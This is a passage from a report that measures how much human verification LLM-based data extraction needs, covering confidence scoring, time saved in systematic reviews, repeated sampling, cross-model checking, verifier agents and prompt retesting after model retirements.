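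The repair takes fairly little labelling. With about 120 labelled fields from the new collection, the AUROC of the location score rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registration forms. Comparing 120 values with the page would take ten minutes at 5 seconds each, although marking locations takes longer. Labelled data also helped in Kumar's study. Applied to receipts without retraining, ExtractConf still ranked fields fairly well (AUROC 0.858), but its probabilities were off by about 24 percentage points on average. Adjusting them on labelled receipts reduced the average error to 2.5 points.

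### A narrow system around the general one

With these additions, the general model is just one component of the OCBC system, which also has a fixed list of fields, an OCR engine, rules for particular types of value, an archive of past layouts (5,180 of them for the real invoices), and a classifier trained on labelled examples. These are largely the parts of a specialised invoice reader, and they bring back its main drawbacks, because somebody has to label the examples and the system works worst on new layouts.

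Unlike the narrow system, the language model produces values for a new supplier's invoice on the first day, even if a clerk has to check them all, and the firm can replace the model without starting again. Harikrishnan and colleagues found that their scores behaved similarly when they swapped Gemini for the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5, though fewer values cleared the threshold. Jin and colleagues point out that banks already have labels from approved historical documents and mandatory sample checks. Much of the set-up is therefore already done for a bank, while a small firm without such an archive would have to do the labelling itself.

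Even a good confidence layer scores only the values a model returns, so it misses any field the model skipped. Such omissions are common. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) compared language models on data extraction from medical studies. The values the models returned were mostly right, but every model left out key information. Task-specific prompts improved the share of information they found by up to 15%. Checking a returned value against its source can take seconds, especially if the program highlights the right place, but a person looking for a missing value has to read the document, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

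### Time saved compared with manual extraction

Coverage is a count of fields, so it doesn't show how many hours people spend on the work. Most studies that time people come from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the details and results of many medical studies into one table. The largest of these is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). In six ongoing reviews, one group of researchers extracted data by hand while another checked and corrected a Claude model's extractions. The comparison covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

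The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 17 seconds for each data element. It was slightly more accurate (91.0% compared with 89.0%), and major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%). With the assisted method, 9.0% of elements were still wrong after people had checked the model's output. Missing items were the most common error in both groups. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that they had trouble tracking time consistently, so the 41 minutes is less certain than the accuracy figures.

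The models in that study ranged from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Newer models have been tested less thoroughly. In *Comparison of GPT-5 Models for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Data Extraction*, Farraia, Shree and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 and two settings of GPT-5.5 on ten clinical trials. The models took roughly three to five minutes per paper, while a person took over an hour. The researchers concluded that a person still had to validate everything, but their comparison leaves out the time this takes. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the plan for a closer replication, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 trials. It will measure agreement, accuracy and whether the model's answers stay the same over a month, but not time. The 41-minute figure therefore still has no equivalent for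 current models.

Two smaller studies did time the checking, with very different results. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, reviewers took an average of 36 minutes to extract data from a study by hand. ChatGPT took 26.6 seconds, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing the output, 36% of the manual time. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* tested LEADS, a model specialised for medical literature. Two researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half of them with LEADS's answers. They averaged 83.3 seconds per task with the answers and 113.9 without, a ratio of 73%. Accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85 with the answers. The researchers said the answers needed verification but helped them find the right passage quickly.

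One likely reason for such differences is the amount of correction needed, which varies by type of data. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was 73% accurate on average. About 9% of patient characteristics and 25% of cost figures were wrong. Every study had at least one extraction error, so no document could have skipped review.

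### How much of the saving comes from routing

A firm can save time by giving a reviewer a draft to check, and it can save more by leaving some fields unchecked. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues at the software company Evidence Prime estimated both savings in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, for a November 2026 conference of the health economics society ISPOR. Their program accepts an extracted value without review, sends it to a person to check, or hides it so that the person fills in the field from scratch.

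Nowak and colleagues assigned effort values without timing the work: 1 for typing a field, 0.25 for checking a correct value, 1.25 for checking and correcting a wrong one, and 0 for a value accepted without review. They also assumed that people correct every error they are shown. Of 272 test fields, the program accepted 116 (42.6%), sent 154 to a person and hid 2. Average effort was 0.248 per field, which is 75.2% less than typing everything but only 33.2% less than checking everything.

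These percentages imply that checking every field would have taken 0.371 of the manual effort per field. Having a draft to check therefore accounts for about 63 of the 75 percentage points saved, and routing accounts for the other 12. The assumed checking effort is plausible, since review in the ChatGPT study took 13 minutes, or 0.36 of the manual time. It would be much too low for the LEADS study, where the ratio was 0.73.

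Routing also let some errors through. Of the 116 accepted values, 95.7% were correct, and the effort measure counts no work for correcting the five that were wrong. Compared with checking everything, routing saved the equivalent of typing 33.5 fields, or 6.7 for each error it missed. If typing a field takes 20 seconds, routing saves time only if a missed error takes less than about two and a quarter minutes to correct on average. That may be true for a misspelt author name, but a wrong treatment effect that reaches the published analysis would take far longer.

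### Curating breast cancer records

The largest reported saving comes from hospital records. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, compared two ways of building a research database on breast cancer surgery at five Korean hospitals. Five surgeons spent about 1,025 hours over seven months collecting data by hand. Two physicians using Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 96 hours over 12 days, 91% less time. The 12 days included two days of validation. Some of the 96 hours went to pasting records into a chat window, which a simple program could do.

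However, the two groups did different work. The surgeons recorded 89 variables for each of 1,366 patients from the full hospital records. The model extracted 31 variables for each of 1,734 other patients, from text that a hospital data system had already collected, sorted and stripped of names. The surgeons took about 30 seconds per variable and the assisted method about 6, so the time saving falls from 91% to 79% when measured per variable. In their seven months, the surgeons also covered records from two years, but the comparison used only one. If the 1,025 hours cover both years, the true saving is even smaller.

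The physicians validated only a sample of 50 patients, with 18 variables each, and found 83 errors in 900 values. The surgeons' own sample had no errors. If the same error rate applied to all 1,734 patients, about 2,900 values for these variables would be wrong in the finished database. In this report's terms, the physicians did an audit sample, and much of the saving came from skipping item checks. Some of the errors were concentrated in the roughly 15% of patients who had more than one operation. In almost half of those cases, the model failed to combine the data from the different operations.

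An error rate of 9% may be acceptable for some research. The model's records matched the national distribution of cancer stages slightly better than the surgeons' did, and contained 41 deaths to the surgeons' 11. Kang and colleagues suggest that tired reviewers overlooked deaths recorded in scattered places. However, they did not confirm that the additional deaths were real, and the two sets of records covered different patients.

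### Comparisons with a specialised extractor

Nearly all of these savings are measured against doing the work by hand. At a firm that already has an invoice reader, clerks see only the fields it flags. Determining whether switching to a language model creates verification labor would require comparing review hours before and after the switch at the same error rate, which few studies come close to doing.

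Comparisons of accuracy are easier to find. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* reports that general models beat older machine-learning methods on the same invoices and coped better with new layouts. Italian auction notices gave a closer result. Alva Principe, Chiarini and Viviani, in *Enhancing Information Extraction with Large Language Models*, wrote a set of grammar rules to find the land-registry numbers of properties for sale, and gave the same task to several language models. On 48 test documents, the rules and the three best Claude models all had F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.95. (F1 combines precision, the share of extracted properties that are right, with recall, the share of actual properties that the system finds.)

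The errors behind these similar scores would create different work for a reviewer. The cheapest of the three models, Claude 3 Haiku, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.93, so it made few false entries but missed about 10 of the 148 properties. The rules missed only about 6, but around one in ten of their entries was wrong. A reviewer could correct the wrong entries one by one but would have to read through long notices to find the missing properties. Unlike the prompts, the rules can also detect when a notice lists two parcels and two subunits without making clear which belongs to which. They leave such passages out instead of guessing, and a program can report them to a person.

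Running costs hardly matter here, since the rules cost about 0.07 cents per document and Haiku about 0.4 cents, both less than a few seconds of a clerk's time. Upkeep matters more, and Alva Principe and colleagues judge that rules cost the most to maintain because each new one needs testing in case it breaks the others. They base this on their own experience and measured neither maintenance hours nor the time needed to check either system's output.

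In one before-and-after count, adding a general model to a rule-based system reduced checking because the model handled cases that the rules had left to people. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026) describes software that screens food packages against a draft regulation. Rules alone reached a decision on 83 of 442 products, or 18.8%. After a vision-language model supplied more evidence from the packages, the same rules decided 40.0%, which cut the number of undecided products from 359 to about 265. On a smaller set with known answers, 38 of the 39 automatic decisions were right, and the one error came from the rules-only stage.

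The study closest to a direct comparison of reviewers' work comes from Bangladesh, where clerks type handwritten land records into a database. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared a small model trained only for this job with Claude Opus 5.5, which received instructions and two worked examples. They calculated that a reviewer would have to change 2.3% of characters in the small model's drafts of index pages and 4.1% in its drafts of full records, compared with 10.3% and 12.0% for Claude. Most of the errors were misread digits, and one wrong digit in a plot number can attach land to the wrong record.

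The narrow model also provides a usable confidence score without an added layer. The score for a field is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the value, and its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.97. At a threshold of 0.99, 52.8% of index pages qualified for a quick check, and 99.3% of those were correct in every field. This error rate is far lower than the OCBC system's, but it was measured on a single type of form from one district. It also varied by village, and in 5 of the 15 test villages fewer than 99% of the qualifying pages were fully correct. Munim and colleagues did not test any confidence signal for Claude.

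Four operators then checked the narrow model's drafts on some pages and typed others by hand. Checking was about three times as fast as typing for both kinds of record, with no loss of accuracy. On index pages, most of the gain again came from the draft and little from the routing, since even full reviews were 2.9 times as fast as typing, compared with 3.3 times for quick checks. A person looks at every page in both kinds of check because an official must be accountable for each record.

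Nobody timed operators correcting Claude's drafts. They would have had three to four and a half times as many characters to correct as with the narrow model, but reading the page takes as long whichever model wrote the draft, so the difference in hours is probably smaller. Munim and colleagues trained the narrow model on about 130,000 pages that clerks had already typed during earlier projects. With 6,000 pages for each task, it did nearly as well, scoring 93.0% and 92.5% on its fields, compared with 95.0% and 96.8% after full training. Claude scored 78.7% and 81.2%. An office without an archive of typed pages would have to type those 6,000 pages before the narrow model could save any work.

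## Asking the model again, or asking a second model

A team that cannot check every output by hand can use more computing to look for mistakes. It can ask the model the same question several times, ask a different model, or have a model check the finished answer. Each option raises computing costs, and it saves human time only if it exposes errors or shows which outputs people can skip checking.

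### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, normally picking each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The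 lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

Such tiny differences matter only where the model's choice was already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token changes, the rest of the text can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that two runs often matched for hundreds of tokens but hardly at all after the first difference.

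Many users can no longer set the temperature to zero. GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 both reject that setting, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

A rule-based tool such as OpenRewrite has no such variation, so someone who has checked an edit once doesn't have to check it again after a rerun. If the output changes after an update, the update must be the reason.

### How much answers vary, and what it costs to stop it

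Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how much answers varied on a realistic checking task. Commercial models read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met individual requirements in US guidance. Each answer contained a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to seven models, each through two services, five times on each of two days.

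None of the 14 combinations of model and service returned identical output for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. The least stable, GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure, changed its label on 18 of the 70 prompts within a day. Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three possible labels across five runs on one requirement, which concerned the number of meters and measurements in a study. Turning down the models' reasoning, where the service allowed it, made labels less stable in seven of eight cases.

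The cited evidence varied more than the labels. Through Anthropic's own service, Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts and its cited passage on 23. An expert who has checked a quotation against its source may therefore find a different quotation after a rerun, even if the label is the same. Changes can also go unnoticed in a short trial. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, but one or two had changed by the next day.

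Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions regardless of batch size, but this slows the model down. Suzuki's own test took 18% longer. Thinking Machines Lab's early version took 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later version. Fixing the order for one request can also slow others that don't need it. When Gond and colleagues added one request that required a fixed order to ten ordinary ones, the server's total output fell to 415 tokens a second, from 931 when all 11 ran normally. Their alternative generates text the fast way, recomputes it in a fixed order and redoes any tokens that differ, so the overhead depends on how many requests need it.

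These overheads are small compared with those of human checking, but a firm gets the benefit only if it runs the model itself and keeps the same hardware. When Suzuki moved an otherwise unchanged system to a different graphics processor, 34 of 776 labels changed. Making outputs repeatable also doesn't make them more accurate. If the model misreads an account number, it will make the same mistake on every run, and the firm loses any warning that variation might have given.

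### Sampling the same model several times

In repeated sampling, which researchers call self-consistency, a program asks the model the same question several times, takes the most common answer, and uses the share of runs that gave it as a confidence score. Variation between runs is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Asking the model again catches errors only if they vary from call to call, and an error rate doesn't measure that. A 5% error rate could mean that the model has an independent 5% chance of misreading any field on each call, so two calls would both be wrong on only 0.25% of fields. But it could also mean that the model misreads the same 5% of fields every time, in which case asking again would catch none of these errors.

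A model that misreads a document seems likely to repeat the error when asked again. In Kumar's test on invoices, agreement between five calls had an AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.705 for the token probabilities from a single call, a modest gain for five times the price. Five calls can also produce only a few different agreement scores, and almost every value passed a cut-off of one half. Jin and colleagues compared agreement between five calls with the model's stated confidence in a single call, across three document collections and two models. Agreement scored between 0.544 and 0.728, and stated confidence scored between 0.550 and 0.736 and did better in four of the six comparisons. They attribute this to systematic errors, where the model returns the same wrong value each time.

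Repeated sampling costs little compared with a clerk's time. The language model that read the Italian auction notices cost about 0.4 cents a document, so five calls would cost 2 cents, while a clerk on $20 an hour who spends 100 seconds checking an invoice costs 56 cents. The extra calls would be worth paying for if they identified the fields the clerk could skip. In the OCBC tests, though, repeated sampling allowed the bank to accept at most 0.4% of fields at a 10% error target.

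On hard questions, a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that students had collected by asking models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, but its consistent answers were wrong only 36% of the time, so a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. Agreement did predict accuracy in all 12 of Ding's tests, but only weakly. The 48% doesn't carry over to documents, because reading an invoice is much easier than answering these questions.

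A second call to the same model is more useful if the prompt is structured differently. When Kumar added such a prompt to all the other signals, AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.928, though the test set was small.

### Asking a different model

A different model should repeat fewer of the first one's mistakes, but how much this helps depends on how many errors the two share. Suppose each misreads 5% of fields. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of fields. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, 3% of all fields are wrong and pass unnoticed because the models agree.

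The table applies this to the firm with 2 million fields a month. It assumes that a clerk settles each disagreement correctly in 5 seconds and that when both answers are wrong, they always match.

| How the firm checks | Fields a clerk sees | Clerk hours a month | Wrong fields that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model repeats every error | None | 0 | 100,000 |
| Second model repeats 60% of errors | 80,000 | 111 | 60,000 |
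| Errors are independent | 190,000 | 264 | 5,000 |
| Clerk checks everything | 2 million | 2,780 | None |

A manager who looks only at the clerks' hours would prefer the second model that agrees with the first most often. But few disagreements can mean either that both models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes, and the firm can't tell which without checking some of the fields where they agree.

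Even with 60% overlap, the clerks find one of the first model's errors for every 10 seconds of work, compared with 100 seconds when they check everything. But about 3.1% of the accepted fields would still be wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, that would fall to roughly 0.28%, which is still too high for a firm that needs 0.1%.

When two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. One pair of closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. As models improve, they make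 fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify which one. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the overlap because they have few wrong options. An invoice allows more possible errors, although a page may contain only two or three dates that a model could confuse.

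Adding a second model has helped with documents. Jin and colleagues' full system accepted about 21% of fields from real invoices at a 5% error target when it used one model, and 28% when it used two. Part of the gain came from choosing the better of two conflicting values. The second model doesn't have to write its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes running the first model's answer through a second model once and measuring how improbable the text is under the second model. This needs no labelled examples, but it can penalise a correct answer for unusual wording, and it works only where the second model's probabilities are the better guide to correctness.

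### Giving a model the job of checking

Testing an answer reveals some errors that generating another answer does not. A checker can test software by running it. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a separate model, called the critic, to check a coding agent's work. The critic had the task description and access to the agent's workspace. It ran its own checks and returned its findings, and the agent then revised its work.

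On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the critic raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the design, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. Results for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 19. Telling the agent to keep working instead of letting it finish produced smaller average gains on most designs, and cost 1.48 to 1.76 times the original across the two coding benchmarks. The two designs that gave the critic a record of the agent's steps gained 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for the two that gave it only the agent's changes. Seeing the steps brought no such advantage on the other coding benchmark.

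Checking too often can waste most of the money spent. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair a program in dozens of small steps. At each step the agent can propose three actions, and a verifier picks one. When the agent's own model verified every step, the cost rose to between 3.0 and 3.9 times the baseline, depending on token prices. A small separate verifier reduced this to between 2.1 and 2.3 times. For the MiniMax agent, self-checking at every step cost 3.35 times as much as no checking and solved slightly fewer tasks.

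Better choices can shorten the work, so checking could in theory pay for itself. Let m be the cost of a checked step divided by the cost of an unchecked one. The agent then breaks even if checking shortens its run by at least:

1 − 1/m

In Zou and colleagues' example, reading the history for an unchecked step costs 4 units and writing an action costs 1. With three candidates, reading costs 5.6 units (because repeated text is discounted), writing costs 3, and the verifier's own reading and writing cost 6. So m is 14.6 / 5, or 2.92, and the run must become 66% shorter to break even. With a free verifier, it would need to become 42% shorter. The largest reduction they observed was 19%.

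Checking fewer steps makes the condition much easier to meet. If the agent verifies only 5% of steps, the run has to shrink by 9% with self-checking and 3% with a free verifier. SWE-Verifier, a small model trained to decide which steps need alternatives, selected 3.4% of the MiniMax agent's steps. The agent's share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost, excluding the cost of running the small model. Each additional solved task cost about as much as five baseline runs, which is probably much cheaper than a developer's time. However, the gain is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated baseline runs.

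Users still don't know which of the remaining 23% failed. In the GDPval formula for expected working time, a machine checker raises the win rate w and adds a little to the model's time M. The review time R stays the same unless people review less.

Checking facts in prose can cost far more than writing it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven models write deliberately misleading articles and then used an AI agent with web search to check them. An article cost 1.45 cents on average to write and 17.9 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, and it passed 100 only for the two cheapest writers. This range mostly reflects differences in writing costs, since checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article.

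At the wages in the GDPval study, eighteen cents pays for only about 14 seconds of an expert's time. A more serious limit than price is that the agent searches only public sources, so a person still has to check claims that depend on private data or an expert's knowledge. Model checkers also vary between runs. In *ScienceArena* (2026), six models each graded the same science answers three times and gave the same verdict every time on 90.1% to 96.7% of items.

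### Verifying within a budget

A firm with a cheap checker and an expensive one can reserve the expensive one for doubtful cases. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, do this with two thresholds. The program accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower, and sends the rest to the expensive checker. It also sends that checker a small random sample of the answers it has already accepted or rejected, and adjusts the thresholds when these checks reveal mistakes.

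On four sets of questions, the method used the expensive checker for 15% to 25% of answers. Total checking cost was 26% to 37% of the cost of using that checker on every answer. But the error limits were loose. The method could accept up to 20% of the wrong answers and reject up to 20% of the right ones. If 5% of invoice fields were wrong, accepting a fifth of those errors would leave 1% of all fields wrong. A firm also couldn't discard a fifth of its correct fields, so a clerk would have to check the rejected ones too, which could roughly double the share of fields that people check.

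The experiment used small, older models, and the expensive checker was either GPT-4o or an automatic grader. Better models might well allow tighter limits. Without the combined method, the cheap checkers, each used alone with its own thresholds, accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong answers.

### When re-querying replaces a human check

Asking again is most worthwhile when a firm processes many documents, can tolerate some errors, and uses a second model from a different company. For the firm with 100,000 invoices a month, raising coverage from 21% to 28% would save about 186 hours of checking, worth around $3,700 at $20 an hour. The second reading would cost $400, at 0.4 cents a document. Image models may cost several times that and still be worth using.

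The firm has to measure how often the second model repeats the first model's errors before it can rely on their agreement. A clerk can check 1,000 random fields in 83 minutes, at 5 seconds each. If the first model's error rate is 5%, about 50 of its values will be wrong, and the firm can count how many of those the second model repeats. If it repeats 30, the estimated overlap is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a poor pairing, but not to promise a bank an error rate of 0.1%.

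Asking the model again adds work and little else when a person must examine every output anyway. In Suzuki's setting, a qualified expert has to compare each quoted passage with its source and take responsibility for the judgment. Five runs would give that expert up to five sets of quotations to read. The extra runs could still be useful if they revealed mistakes the expert would miss, but the expert would still have to check the passages.

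Re-querying is even harder to justify when a firm uses agreement as a reason to stop sampling. The remaining errors are the ones the models share, so further queries to the same models are unlikely to find them, but a clerk with the original page still can.

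## Retesting prompts when the model changes

A firm that rents a general model has to move when the supplier retires the version it uses, whereas a firm that runs its own narrow system decides when to retrain it or edit its rules and can keep using the old version in the meantime. A prompt written for one version of a general model may work differently on the next, so someone has to find out what got worse. Since this retesting doesn't grow with the number of documents, it is most burdensome for firms with many different prompts and few documents for each.

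### How long a model version lasts

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. The 2025 versions it has retired or is about to retire last 12 to 15 months, going by the dates in their names. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Microsoft gives most general models 18 months and grants no extensions. Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out.

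| Host | Version | Time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | 2 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 16 months | 6 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 21 months | 3 months |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 | 18 months | Date set at launch |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 months | No minimum stated |

A firm that uses a dated version name keeps the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) until the retirement date, after which requests fail. Microsoft instead moves most standard customers to a replacement automatically, and those who opt out lose the service at retirement. On March 31, 2026, it moved standard users of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days ahead, in case a better model appears, so firms don't get the full 18 months to prepare for it.

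OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a period of extended access at higher prices. For models launched since September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. Fine-tuning a rented model on the firm's own examples doesn't keep it available, since OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base models.

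Open weights prevent forced retirement, because a firm can keep a downloaded model for as long as it likes. But the firm has to run the model itself or pay someone else to, and Suzuki found that even a new graphics processor can change some answers. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes a migration at the software company Verint, which ruled out some models because dedicated hosting outside the US cost too much. The main replacement it chose, Qwen3-32B, has open weights, so Verint could avoid another forced move by hosting the model itself.

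Models can also change without a new name. Google's undated names point to the latest stable version. Even a fixed version can give worse answers when the servers running it change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4's answers, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suspect a silent update. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the failure just as well.

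*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running regression tests continuously, because a monitor that tracks only errors and slow responses will not detect slightly worse answers. This is practical when software can grade the answers, but much less so when people have to read them.

Many developers do not act in time even on the changes that suppliers announce. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Two people who read a sample classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live system. Longer notice seems to help. Only about 13% of moves away from one OpenAI service with a year's notice were late, though the move required a rewrite, which may also have encouraged planning.

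The code changes were small, with a median of six added lines for applications that only sent prompts. Only 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had hidden the failure. One app for identifying dog breeds, for example, had answered "Golden Retriever" every time. These are open-source projects, many probably hobbies, so firms may well be more careful.

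### Running a prompt regression test

A prompt regression test starts with a fixed set of cases. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the set at Tursio, whose software turns English questions into database queries. After two forced moves between OpenAI models, the team drew 110 questions from customers' workloads and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. The hard ones included questions that had failed after earlier model changes. Software generated some of the cases, but a person had to check that they made sense. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends combining core tasks with past failures, and rerunning the set whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes.

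Someone then records the right answer to each case. For an invoice total this is one number, but for free text the team needs rules about what counts as right. At Verint, three developers graded the same answers from a system that helps call-centre staff. They disagreed about a reply that named only two of the benefits available to someone who had lost a job. They eventually decided that if a question asks for a list, an incomplete list is wrong. In another case, one developer misread the source and passed a false answer.

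Next, the team runs the old and new models on the same cases and changes nothing else. If it also rewrites the prompt, it can't tell which change caused a failure, and *AI Assurance* rates changing both at once as the riskiest combination. A program then lists the cases whose results changed. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic, the share of requests for which two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering or passing the request to a person. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so the statistic only shows a reviewer where to look. It also misses answers that become wrong without changing the kind of outcome, so the team still has to score answers for correctness. Comparing scores by subgroup, such as supplier or document type, can reveal faults that don't show in the average.

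Finally, the team repairs the prompt and runs every test again. Tursio's old prompts passed all tests on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the old model had added unasked, such as sorting results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". Rewriting the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, raised the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%. However, the team revises prompts until every test passes, so the 100% shows that it fixed the known faults but is weak evidence of how the prompts will handle new requests. Testing on cases held back until the end would give a fairer estimate.

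### One update, opposite effects

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, made an early case for testing prompts this way. They used five versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022 and 2023 to label online comments as toxic or harmless, with four prompts. Between the March and June 2023 versions, the accuracy of the simplest prompt on general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. A team choosing between these two prompts in March would have picked the one that was worse by June. OpenAI updated the model without changing its name, so the team might not have known to retest. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers have to track prompt and model versions together.

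An update can also improve accuracy on one kind of text and reduce it on another. The move from one 2022 version to the next raised average accuracy by about 12 percentage points on general comments but lowered it by about 17 on discussions among programmers. About 90% of the newly wrong answers on those discussions involved toxic ones, which made up only 42.5% of the set and are probably the cases a moderator would care about most.

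In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the model gave the same answer on all 20 runs, so asking it several times would have given no warning. The accuracy figures for general comments need some caution because 959 of the 1,000 comments were harmless. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the prompts, so the changes in accuracy mostly reflect false alarms.

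### How long a migration takes

Reading the changed answers takes much of a reviewer's time, and *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool to speed it up. One language model describes how the old and new outputs differ, and another marks the outputs that show each difference. In 15-minute sessions, 12 people experienced in writing prompts looked for planted errors. They found 165 with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet. In sessions of the same length spent moving a prompt to another model, people tried an average of 4.6 edits with the tool and 2.6 without it. In a separate test, though, the tool marked only 38% of the outputs that contained a given error, so a reviewer who read only the marked outputs would miss most of those with the error.

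Few teams have published how long a whole migration takes. Tursio's first took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say their test set and procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. Both figures are elapsed times and leave out how many people were involved. A two-month migration would use up all of Anthropic's minimum notice. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, expect the prompt work after a model change to equal that for a new application, but they give no measurements. Verint's experience suggests this is too pessimistic. Its engineers rewrote their prompt by hand and with two automatic tools, and none of the new prompts was clearly better than the old one.

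### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a prompt gives the right answer in 95% of cases, and the firm wants to know if a new model lowers this to 93%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). If it tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of cases per version is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

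Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the standard normal values for the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The bracket comes to 0.1126 and the divisor to 0.0004, so each version needs about 2,200 cases, or 4,400 in all.

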